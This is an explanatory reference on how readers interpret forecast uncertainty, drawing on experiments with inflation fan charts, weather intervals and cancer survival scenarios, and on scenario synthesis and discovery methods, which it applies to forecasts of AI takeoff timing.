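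The paper's main results measure how far each person's prediction was from the bank's forecast, so "trust" here means staying close to that forecast. At the start, 65 percent of predictions for the third year were within half a percentage point of the bank's forecast. That share rose to 90 percent after people saw the forecast, fell back to 65 percent after the miss, and recovered to 84 percent after the update.

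The table shows how the fan chart changed predictions for the third year. An "unlucky" miss is one that moves inflation away from the bank's forecast for that year.

| Stage | Distance from the bank's forecast, fan chart compared with line |
|---|---|
| After seeing the forecast | 0.03 points further |
| After a miss of any kind | 0.01 points closer (could be chance) |
| After an unlucky miss | 0.05 points closer |
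| After a large unlucky miss | 0.12 points closer |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | 0.25 points closer |
| After the bank's update, following a large unlucky miss upwards | 0.04 points closer (could be chance) |

People who saw only a line therefore stayed slightly closer to the forecast until it missed badly. After the worst misses, they strayed 0.29 points further from it than after other misses, while fan chart readers strayed hardly any further. McMahon and colleagues call the fan chart an insurance policy for the bank's credibility. The 95 percent interval for the fan chart's effect after the worst misses is about 0.14 to 0.37 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

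Whether a fan chart is worth using depends on how often bad misses happen. In their conclusion, the researchers put the benefit at about five times the drawback (0.26 points against 0.05). Their own table gives 0.25 and 0.03, a ratio of about eight. At that ratio, the benefit outweighs the drawback if a large unlucky miss upwards follows more than about one forecast in eight. Averaged over all the misses in the experiment, the benefit was smaller than the drawback and could have been zero.

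The width of the band made no significant difference to how close people stayed to the forecast, but it did affect how uncertain they thought inflation was. At each stage, the researchers asked people for a range that would "almost certainly" include the true value. Such a range should be much wider than 1.25 percentage points, the width of the range that held the middle half of past inflation, but between 65 and 75 percent of the ranges people gave were narrower.

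People shown a line gave ranges about 1.0 point wide on average. Those shown the 70 percent band gave ranges of almost the same width, and those shown the 90 percent band gave ranges about 0.12 points wider. After a large unlucky miss upwards, the 90 percent band group gave ranges about 0.18 points wider than the line group, while the 70 percent band group stayed within 0.03 points of the line group.

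These gains are small compared with the remaining error. The middle half of simulations from the model that generated the data spanned 1.4 points. If the distribution was a bell curve, its 90 percent band was about 3.4 points wide. People who had just seen a band covering 90 percent of outcomes still gave an "almost certain" range of about 1.1 points.

The payment scheme may explain some of this. People earned money when the outcome fell inside their range, and more if the range was narrower, so they could earn more on average by naming a range they were less than almost certain of. Many also first accepted the form's default range of 1.4 points, then narrowed it after seeing the bank's forecast.

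### An experiment that favoured the single line

An earlier laboratory experiment found a larger drawback to showing uncertainty. Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, put participants in groups of seven and asked them to predict inflation one and two periods ahead, over two sequences of 30 periods. Some groups saw no central bank forecast, some saw a forecast line, and some saw the same line with a band extending one standard deviation above and below it, which covers about 68 percent of a bell curve. Each group's median prediction helped determine inflation in its simulated economy.

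Without a forecast, about 14 percent of inexperienced participants made nearly rational predictions for the next period, where rational means consistent with the model behind the economy. That rose to 86 percent with the line and to 57 percent with the line and band. Adding the band also led to larger errors, more disagreement and less use of the bank's forecast for the period after next.

The result comes from an experiment in which participants benefited from agreeing with each other. Inflation in the simulated economy rose when people expected it to rise, so each person's best prediction depended on what the other six members of the group would predict. A single line gave everyone the same number to settle on. Rholes and Petersen tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with only one person in each economy. People relied on the forecast much less, and neither the line nor the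 band consistently reduced disagreement or uncertainty. They concluded that the forecast helps people mainly by letting them coordinate.

Rholes and Petersen also considered it a drawback that the band made participants less sure of their own predictions. McMahon and colleagues, who include Rholes, treated the same reaction (wider ranges) as learning, because people had been too sure to begin with. A central bank that wants everyone to expect 2 percent has some reason to prefer the first view, but a forecaster who wants readers to know how much could go wrong should take the second.

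### When readers take the band for something else

Participants in both central bank experiments knew that the band showed uncertainty, but readers who come across a chart on their own may not. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli (2021) review studies of what they call the deterministic construal error, in which people mistake a picture of uncertainty for a prediction of something definite.

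In tests of weather forecasts, a bracket around a forecast temperature marked the range that had an 80 percent chance of containing the real temperature, and a prominent key explained each number. Even so, 36 percent of participants took the top of the bracket for the day's high and the bottom for the night's low. The mistake affected their decisions, such as whether to issue a frost warning.

Joslyn and Savelli tried to prevent the error by redrawing the chart. They drew the bracket with broken lines, blurred its ends, turned it around, moved the key inside it, and added a separate line showing the real daily highs and lows. People still made the error at about the same rate. Replacing the bracket with the forecast temperature and a plus-or-minus number did not remove the error either. When the researchers presented the same information in text alone, 94 percent of participants identified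 the high and low correctly.

Hurricane maps cause a similar problem. The cone shows where the centre of the storm might go, and it widens because the path becomes less certain. Many people think it shows the size of the storm and that the storm will grow. Fan charts widen for the same reason, but people may be less likely to mistake the width of an inflation forecast for a physical size.

Experts make these mistakes too. A third of professional weather forecasters misread a map on which deeper colour meant a higher probability of rain, thinking the colour showed how much rain would fall. *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts* tested people at the 2016 United Nations climate conference with graphs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Depending on the question, between 14 and 50 percent answered correctly, and most of those who were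 wrong did not realise it. Attendees were especially likely to make mistakes when a graph broke an ordinary expectation, such as the expectation that a scale rises evenly from left to right. Logarithmic charts of compute growth break that expectation too.

Even people who know that a band shows uncertainty have to guess how the probability is spread inside it. In Joslyn and Savelli's review, some studies found that people assume something like a bell curve, and others found that they assume all values in the band are about equally likely. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) studied this in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, using intervals for the yearly rainfall of fictitious towns. The rainfall roughly followed a bell curve, but Joslyn and Savelli cite the study as evidence that people imagine a flat distribution.

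Readers also give the edges of a band too much meaning. In experiments with prediction intervals, people treated the edge as the border between a right and a wrong forecast, even though the forecaster could as easily have drawn a 50 percent interval as a 90 percent one. But when the forecaster described the upper limit as a value that "can" occur, people accepted outcomes on both sides of it as consistent with the forecast. In the Dutch interviews about pension statements, some savers mistook the 5th and 95th percentiles for the lowest and highest possible pensions.

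Readers also put too much confidence in the central value. When experimenters showed people a whole distribution and asked for a prediction, most chose the middle and most common outcome but overestimated its probability. In the worked example at the start of this reference, the most likely arrival year had a probability of only 15 percent.

Despite these errors, numbers about uncertainty usually help readers. In Joslyn and Savelli's tests, people given an interval made better decisions than people given a single temperature, and the interval worked as well in text as it did as a bracket. Other experiments from the same laboratory found that people given numerical probabilities trusted the forecast more and lost less of that trust when it was wrong, whatever their level of education. These results support the insurance effect with a different kind of forecast and without a chart.

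In a test with temperature forecasts, showing people an interval made them more confident, the opposite of what happened in the inflation experiment. People who saw only a single temperature expected a wider range of outcomes than people who saw the interval. Participants had years of experience with weather forecasts that missed and knew how far to trust one, whereas people in the inflation experiment began with ranges that were much too narrow.

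### Tests of named scenarios

The inflation study probably showed participants scenario charts but left them out of its analysis. Its 375 participants saw five charts each, or 1,875 in total, but the analysis covers only 1,132 of these. Most of the rest were probably scenario charts, because the appendix includes questions about them. One question asks whether the outcome in a scenario will definitely occur if the event behind it does, or is only most likely to occur.

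*Monetary Policy and Uncertainty* (McMahon, 2025), a set of slides for central bankers, summarises early results. The public found scenario charts harder to read than other kinds of chart, both for the expected path and for the uncertainty around it. McMahon warns that scenario charts "can confuse", but calls a scenario together with uncertainty "helpful". That would favour the format the Bank of England returned to in July 2026, with fan charts and scenarios side by side. The slides give no figures for these findings, and McMahon described the work as still in progress.

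Doctors have tried using named scenarios to describe the life expectancy of real patients. In Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2022), *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, 33 Australian cancer specialists estimated survival for patients with incurable cancer by giving the median survival time for a group of similar patients. A web tool then used simple multiplication to turn each median into three scenarios. The table shows the result for a median of 12 months.

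| Scenario | Rule | Survival time | Share of patients it should cover | Share it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Up to a quarter of the median | Under 3 months | 5–10% | 7% |
| Most likely | Half to double the median | 6 to 24 months | 50% | 51% |
| Best case | Three times the median or more | 36 months or longer | 10% | 13% |

This differs from the usual three scenarios in two ways. Each scenario is a range with a known probability, and the middle one can fairly be called most likely because it covers half the patients. Together the three cover only about 70 percent of patients, and those who live for 4 months or 30 months fall between them. The format also suits a waiting time with a long upper tail, because the most likely range extends 6 months below the median and 12 months above it.

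Of the patients who answered, 91 percent found the explanation helpful and 96 percent said it made sense. More of them valued hearing the best case (92 percent), the most likely case (86 percent) or the worst case (81 percent) than the median (78 percent). About 41 percent found the information upsetting. In an earlier survey by the same group, 88 percent of 505 people with experience of cancer preferred three scenarios for a hypothetical patient, and 5 percent preferred the median alone.

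Nahm and colleagues did not test what patients understood. A patient could find the explanation helpful and still believe the worst case was the shortest possible survival. The study had no comparison group and included only patients who wanted numbers, and 146 of 222 returned a questionnaire. It shows that people like scenarios and that scenarios built from a median can be well calibrated.

Readers may take the middle of three scenarios for the most likely one. The closest evidence comes from the Dutch pension interviews, in which people read the middle amount that way, although the graphic also emphasised it. This makes Charles Goodhart's warning about odd numbers of scenarios plausible, but the warning rests more on experience than on experiments.

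Verbal labels are a weak substitute for numerical probabilities. Joslyn and Savelli cite studies in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50 to 99 percent. For "possible", answers clustered around 5 percent and 55 percent. Two readers of a scenario labelled "possible" could differ about its probability by a factor of ten without either noticing.

### New Zealand's change of format

Statistics New Zealand used to publish nine scenarios for the future population, which combined low, middle and high assumptions about births, deaths and migration. It later switched to a stochastic projection.

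In a working paper, *Experimental stochastic population projections for New Zealand*, the agency explained that the old method's low and high assumptions for the three inputs did not correspond to any consistent probability. The gap between the low and high scenarios therefore covered different amounts of the uncertainty across years and across characteristics of the population. A user who found the gap a reasonable guide to the population in 2030 could not assume the same for 2060. The low-cost and high-cost scenarios for US Social Security have the same weakness. The agency found few practical obstacles to the new method, apart from the extra work of measuring the uncertainty and running the simulations.

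Dunstan and Ball (2016), in *Demographic Projections*, describe the change from the viewpoints of the agency and one of its main users, the New Zealand Treasury. They found it less difficult than one might expect. The agency could model some inputs simply and others in detail, and convert one type of projection at a time. Users were keen to know which results were fairly certain and which were not. The paper is an account by the people who made the change and doesn't measure what users understood.

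Some readers took time to adjust to probabilistic projections. In *Colin Lynch of Statistics NZ responds to some recent criticism*, the deputy government statistician replied to an opinion article that still described the agency's projections as "nine different scenarios". Lynch explained that probabilistic projections had replaced those scenarios, and that the article also relied on local projections from 2007 that the agency had since updated twice. Even with the new format, Lynch had to explain that the projections were not forecasts, because they did not try to anticipate major policy changes.

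### What carries over to AI forecasts

The tests strongly suggest that readers will take a single date for AI as more certain than it is. Half the public made that mistake with a line on an inflation chart, and newspapers did something similar with the dates from *AI 2027*. Plain text should also work better than a chart for AI forecasts, because "a 20 percent chance by the end of 2027" leaves less to misinterpret than a shaded band, and people reading a news site will rarely have a researcher's explanation beside the chart.

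The drawback that Rholes and Petersen measured probably matters less for AI forecasts. In their experiment, people did better when they all settled on the same number. Readers of an AI forecast have little need to agree with one another, and a forecast that makes them less sure of a date may be working as intended.

It is harder to say whether a fan chart would protect an AI forecaster's reputation. In the experiment, the outcome arrived after one year, but the AI Futures Project's forecasts concern events that may be years away. Readers mostly see revisions, which the project has published several times in 2026. *Trusting an uncertain forecaster* (Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, 2015) tested revisions to interval forecasts of climate change. People trusted an expert who narrowed the interval more than one who widened it. AI forecasters may have to widen their ranges if progress is slower than expected,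 and readers could trust them less for making an honest correction.

The insurance effect also has a drawback for readers. In McMahon and colleagues' experiment, the bands were correct because the researchers generated the data themselves. People stayed equally close to the forecast whether they saw a 70 or a 90 percent band. If simply showing a band protects credibility, a band based on guesses may protect it just as well as an accurate one. AI forecasters have no long record of past errors against which to check their bands.

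Skew is the largest difference. The inflation charts came from symmetric shocks, so the most likely value was also the median and the mean, and participants did not have to tell them apart. For AI arrival dates, the three values can be years apart. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder were 2027.5 and 2085. A reader who assumed a flat distribution or a bell curve between them would put the middle at 2056, about 24 years after Lifland's median. If people assume a distribution within the band, as they did in the rainfall and weather studies, a percentile range without its median would mislead them badly.

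Readers of AI forecasts also want to know when something will happen, while the inflation charts showed how high a quantity would be at a given time. To get a date from a fan chart of effective compute, a reader has to find where the band reaches the required level, and none of the inflation questions asked people to do this. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment in which people had to decide when to be at a bus stop. People who knew the uncertainty in the arrival time made better decisions than people who saw a single time. The best charts were a curve of the probability that the bus had arrived by each minute, and a plot with more dots over the more likely minutes. AI modellers can draw both from their simulations.

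Plotting individual simulations is likely to produce a different bias. In a test with forecasts of ice thickness for shipping, people who saw a bundle of separate lines judged the forecast more uncertain than did people who saw the same information as a fan or box plot, although their decisions were similar. METR's chart of 40 runs uses this format. Users found histograms more intuitive than smooth probability curves in initial testing for *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, which compared six ways to present Monte Carlo results.

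People learn roughly how wide the range around a weather forecast should be by seeing how far off forecasts turn out to be. Nobody has that experience with the arrival of AGI, and the inflation experiment suggests that without it most people guess too narrow a range. Showing them a 90 percent band widened their guesses a little, and a 70 percent band hardly widened them. An AI modeller who shows only the middle half of the simulations, or a two-thirds range like the Congressional Budget Office's, should therefore not expect readers to imagine how far the other outcomes extend.

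## Drawing named scenarios from a distribution

Named scenarios describe what would cause an outcome, which a fan chart of probabilities doesn't show, but they usually have no probabilities themselves. Scenario synthesis calculates how much weight each existing scenario needs for the set to match a distribution. Scenario discovery instead starts with thousands of simulations and searches them for the combinations of inputs that lead to outcomes people care about.

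### Scenario synthesis

In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025), the user first chooses a reference distribution that seems to give a good overall picture of the risks. It can come from a statistical model, a survey or a forecaster's judgement. Each scenario also needs a distribution, showing the spread of outcomes if its assumptions hold. If a scenario is a single line, the user changes the baseline's distribution as little as possible to make its median match that line.

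The next step is to mix the scenario distributions:

f(y) = α₁p₁(y) + α₂p₂(y) + α₃p₃(y) + …

Here y is an outcome, such as GDP growth, and p₁(y) is the probability of that outcome under the first scenario. The weights α add up to 1. A computer searches for the weights that bring the mixture f closest to the reference p.

Adrian and colleagues measure closeness with a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether an outcome comes from the mixture or the reference, and a player who knows both distributions has to judge which one produced it. The score is the average probability that the player gives to the wrong answer:

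score = Σ f(y)p(y) ÷ (f(y) + p(y)), added up over all outcomes

It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the distributions are identical, because the player can then only guess. A second number, the effective sample size, shows how well the mixture covers the reference:

coverage = 1 ÷ Σ (f(y)² ÷ p(y))

Coverage is 100 percent for a perfect match and falls as the mixture puts probability in the wrong places.

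Adrian and colleagues tried the method on scenarios that Federal Reserve staff had prepared in December 2007, the month in which the US recession began. The 2007 scenarios left about 28 percent of the reference uncovered, compared with about 9 percent for the scenarios of December 2018, a calmer time. The researchers also added an artificial "backstop" scenario with a very wide spread. In 2007 it received as much weight as the staff's baseline, a sign that the staff had left out an important risk.

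The 2007 reference came from a statistical method that did not exist in 2007. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, repeated the exercise with two forecasts from the time:

| Reference | Chance that GDP would shrink in 2008 | Weight on the "credit crunch" scenario | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed staff | 25% | 24% | 69% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 7% | 1% | 75% |

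The same scenario therefore received about 18 times as much weight with one reference as with the other (23.8 percent against 1.3 percent before rounding). The scenarios also covered the survey better, although the survey had largely missed the coming recession. Scenarios can easily cover a reference that includes little risk, so high coverage is reassuring only if the reference is good.

The weights usually aren't probabilities, though they look like them. Adrian and colleagues explain that a weight equals a probability if the scenarios and the reference come from the same model and the scenarios' assumptions cover every possibility without overlapping. Otherwise, it measures only how useful a scenario is, relative to the others in the set, for matching the reference.

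### The Bank of England's three scenarios

In July 2026 Bank of England staff applied the method to the April scenarios, which ranged from a short energy shock (A) to a severe one with strong wage and price responses (C). *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference from a survey that asks UK firms how likely different inflation rates are. Scenario B received nearly two thirds of the weight, C one third and A almost none.

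For inflation one year ahead, the three scenarios together covered 99 percent of the risks in the lower, central and upper parts of the firms' distribution. When the staff left out scenario C, coverage fell to between 87 and 89 percent. For inflation three years ahead, Adrian and colleagues report that the Bank's staff found coverage of about 87 percent even with all three scenarios.

A's small weight does not mean that a short energy shock was almost impossible, because A and B have similar inflation paths and either can fill much the same part of the distribution. Adrian and colleagues warn that when two scenarios are nearly alike, a tiny change in the inputs can move all the weight from one to the other. To prevent this, they add a small penalty for weights close to zero.

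Brignone and colleagues conclude that all three scenarios are needed to cover the risks to inflation. Their figures support this only for scenario C, since they report no test without A, and removing a scenario with almost no weight would presumably have changed little.

C's weight is not a probability either. Alan Taylor, the committee member who criticised the April format, had put C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile, which is hard to reconcile with a one-in-three chance. But firms can expect high inflation for reasons unrelated to energy, and C was the only scenario that could match those expectations.

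The staff also applied the method to interest rates, using model-based paths for Bank Rate in each scenario and a reference distribution derived from option prices. Scenarios A and B covered 41 percent of the upper part of that distribution, and adding C raised this to 94 percent. The mixture had two peaks, a larger one for A and B and a smaller one at higher rates for C. The peaks come from mixing a few distinct scenarios, so they are not evidence that traders expected one of two futures.

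### Scenario discovery

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described scenario discovery in a 2010 article, and planners have since used it for climate policy and water management. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines a scenario in this method as a set of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. The analyst therefore starts with a plan and a definition of failure.

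The analyst runs a simulation model many times, varying the uncertain inputs across wide ranges, and marks every run in which the plan fails. An algorithm then looks for what the marked runs have in common and describes each group of them as a "box", a short list of limits on the inputs. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant 2009) gives an invented example in which one box contains the runs with growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4.

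A common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that holds all the runs and repeatedly shaves a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of marked runs in the box. It can later move the edges outwards again if it has cut too much. This produces a series of smaller and smaller boxes, and the analyst chooses among them using three measures:

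- Density is the share of runs in the box that are marked.
- Coverage is the share of all marked runs that the box contains. (This is a different quantity from coverage in scenario synthesis.)
- Interpretability is higher when there are fewer boxes and fewer limits on the inputs.

Improving a box's density, coverage or ease of description usually makes at least one of the others worse. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial that follows Bryant and Lempert's work, analyzes 882 runs, 89 of them marked. The first box contains 45 runs, all marked, so its density is 100 percent. But its coverage is only 51 percent, and it needs limits on six inputs, too many for a short name. A larger box with fewer limits would be easier to describe but would include runs in which the plan succeeds.

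Finally, the analyst names the chosen boxes, looks for changes that would make the plan work in them, and tests the revised plan the same way.

If a modeller draws the inputs from distributions that represent their beliefs, as the AI Futures Project does, the share of runs in a box is the box's probability according to those beliefs. Analysts often sample every input evenly across its range instead, because they can't agree on a better distribution. The share then depends on how wide they made the ranges, so it isn't necessarily a probability.

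### Naming cases in a takeoff model

The earlier takeoff example shows how this could work for AI. Takeoff lasts 3 years if returns to software research are above 1 and the ceiling on useful research effort rises fast, and 10 years otherwise. The two conditions are independent, and each has a 60 percent chance of holding. Suppose a government needs five years to set up an inspection system for AI companies. In about 3,600 of 10,000 simulations, takeoff is too short for this plan.

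| Box | Runs | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns above 1 | 6,000 | 60% fast | All fast runs |
| Returns above 1, ceiling rises fast enough | 3,600 | 100% fast | All fast runs |
| Returns below 1 | 4,000 | 100% slow | 62.5% of slow runs |
| Returns above 1, ceiling rises too slowly | 2,400 | 100% slow | 37.5% of slow runs |

The fast case needs only one box, which a modeller could name after its mechanism, "AI research speeds itself up, 36 percent". The slow case, at 64 percent, needs two, one for "good ideas run out" and another for "extra researchers get in each other's way". The division between these two is partly arbitrary, because both conditions fail in 1,600 runs. The table counts those runs under the first mechanism, which gives 40 and 24 percent. Counting them under the second would reverse the two figures.

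These boxes are perfect only because the example has sharp thresholds. In a real model, the duration would change gradually with the inputs, and some fast runs would fall outside the box. Thomas Kwa's analysis of METR's model came close to scenario discovery when it found that AI research automation usually happens after 2036 only if two particular inputs are both high. Those two limits define a box, which a modeller could name "slow progress" and report with its density and coverage.

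A single fan chart of the example would hide the two clusters. Suppose the chart shows takeoff progress from 0 to 100 percent, and each run progresses at a steady rate. After three years, 36 percent of the runs have finished and the other 64 percent are 30 percent of the way through. The 10th percentile and the median are both 30 percent, and the 90th percentile is 100 percent, so the median lies on the lower edge of the shaded band and no run falls between the band's edges.

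Someone who planned for the middle of the band would be preparing for a future that never occurs in the model. One year after takeoff began, the fast runs would be a third of the way through and the slow runs a tenth, so good measurements could show which case was under way, but the chart would lead readers to expect wide uncertainty for years. More realistic simulations would blur the clusters, but a gap would remain as long as the spread within each was small compared with the distance between them. Drawing a separate fan for each case, with its probability beside it, would show the gap.

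Scenario synthesis adds little if the reference distribution comes from the same model as the scenarios. The fast and slow cases together include all of the model's simulations, so their weights are 36 and 64 percent, with no probability left over. The method is more informative with an outside reference, such as Tom Davidson's personal probabilities for the length of takeoff: 25 percent for less than a year, 25 percent for one to three years, 30 percent for three to ten and 20 percent for longer.

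To compare the two, suppose that the cases have some spread around 3 and 10 years. Half the fast runs take one to three years and half take three to ten. Half the slow runs take three to ten years and half take longer. With these four ranges of duration, the best weights are:

| Reference | Cases | Weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own simulations | Fast, slow | 36%, 64% | 100% |
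| Davidson's probabilities | Fast, slow | 56%, 44% | 72% |
| Davidson's probabilities | Under a year, fast, slow | 25%, 42%, 33% | 97% |

The second row shows that the model has no case for the very short takeoffs to which Davidson gives a quarter of the probability. Adding one raises coverage to 97 percent, but the example model can't produce such a takeoff, so the modeller would have to decide whether the model lacks a mechanism or Davidson is wrong. Using only four ranges makes the match look closer than it is, and the comparison makes sense only if the model and Davidson define takeoff in the same way.

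Synthesis could not determine how much of the slow case to attribute to each of its two mechanisms, because both give a takeoff of about 10 years. Adrian and colleagues had the same difficulty with a 2018 scenario called "supply constraints". It had the same growth as the baseline, so they could distinguish the two only after adding inflation. For AI, the second variable could be the share of AI researchers' work that has to wait for other steps.

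### The argument over probabilities

Climate scientists have argued about whether scenarios should have probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Its experts said it was impossible to assign a likelihood to any of them. In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* for probabilities, and Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, argued against them.

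Supporters of probabilities say that people can't make good decisions about risk without them, and that if experts won't estimate how likely a scenario is, politicians will make their own estimates to suit their aims. Schneider still held a similar view in 2010, when he told a US House committee that experts should try to agree on how confident they were in each important conclusion. Likelihoods had already become more common in studies of climate impacts and adaptation between 2001 and 2007, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007).

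Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, accept probabilities for physical quantities that researchers can estimate from data, such as how much the climate warms in response to greenhouse gases. They object to assigning probabilities in the same way to population, technology and economic growth, which influence one another and may not behave in this century as they did in the last. They call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values by which to judge the results. Experts' probabilities may then be wrong, and decision-makers tend to believe the ones that fit their existing priorities.

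AI growth models meet this definition because forecasters disagree about the equations, and METR described its input ranges as educated guesses. In the example, the fast case has a 36 percent chance if its two conditions are independent and each has a probability of 60 percent. That chance falls to 16 percent if each condition is at 40 percent, and rises to 64 percent if each is at 80. If the conditions are dependent, the chance could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent even with both at 60. Publishing a figure of 36 percent would make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

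Readers can still form their own probabilities when a report leaves them out. When the Bank of England published three scenarios without probabilities, people could easily take the middle one for the central forecast. Some institutions have assigned probabilities to scenarios for years. New York Fed staff used judgement to weight their scenarios and combined them into one distribution. Adrian and colleagues note that private forecasting firms often attach probabilities because their clients want them.

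Detail creates another problem for scenarios without probabilities. Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable to most people and makes other routes to the same outcome harder for them to imagine. Each added detail actually makes the whole story less likely. A reader of *AI 2027* could therefore believe the whole story because it is vivid, or reject one of its details and so dismiss fast AI progress that could happen in another way.

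Storylines help modellers keep their assumptions consistent. van Vuuren (2008) explains that a storyline records the logic connecting a scenario's assumptions and makes modellers think more creatively about the future. In a simulation, the modeller must specify those connections as correlations between inputs, which is hard if nobody has measured them.

Defining a scenario as a region instead of a single path resolves part of the disagreement. Morgan points out in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* that a cone or a region can have a probability but a line cannot. The chance that events follow *AI 2027* exactly is practically zero, whereas "takeoff lasts less than five years because AI research speeds itself up" covers many possible histories and can have a substantial probability. The boxes that scenario discovery finds are regions of this kind.

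Lempert and colleagues would use probabilities at the end of the analysis, to ask how likely the fast case must be to change a decision rather than how likely it is. Suppose that preparing for a fast takeoff costs 1 unit and being caught unprepared causes a loss of 5. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the fast case has a probability above 20 percent. Forecasters who put it at 36 and 56 percent would then both prepare. A forecaster who gave each of the two conditions a probability below about 45 percent would not, so the useful dispute is about whether the conditions are that unlikely.

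This approach also relies on judgement, because somebody has to choose the model, the range of each input and the plans to compare. Lempert and colleagues admit that it is in many respects more subjective than starting from probabilities. It is also less helpful when there are few ways to hedge. A government that could afford either inspections or a large research programme, but not both, would still need to know how likely the fast case is.

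Morgan proposes handling growing uncertainty by switching to simpler models for the more distant future and eventually estimating only upper and lower limits. For AI, this would favour a few broad cases over a detailed story about the 2030s.

Keeping the same cases from one forecast to the next would also make revisions easier to follow. Adrian and colleagues point out that central banks often signal a change in risk by adding or dropping scenarios, whereas with probability weights they can keep the same scenarios and show the change in numbers. If the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 was twice as likely in the fast case as in the slow one, the probability of the fast case would rise from 36 to 53 percent, and its name and definition would stay the same. Readers who thought the evidence was weaker could use a lower ratio and calculate their own probability.
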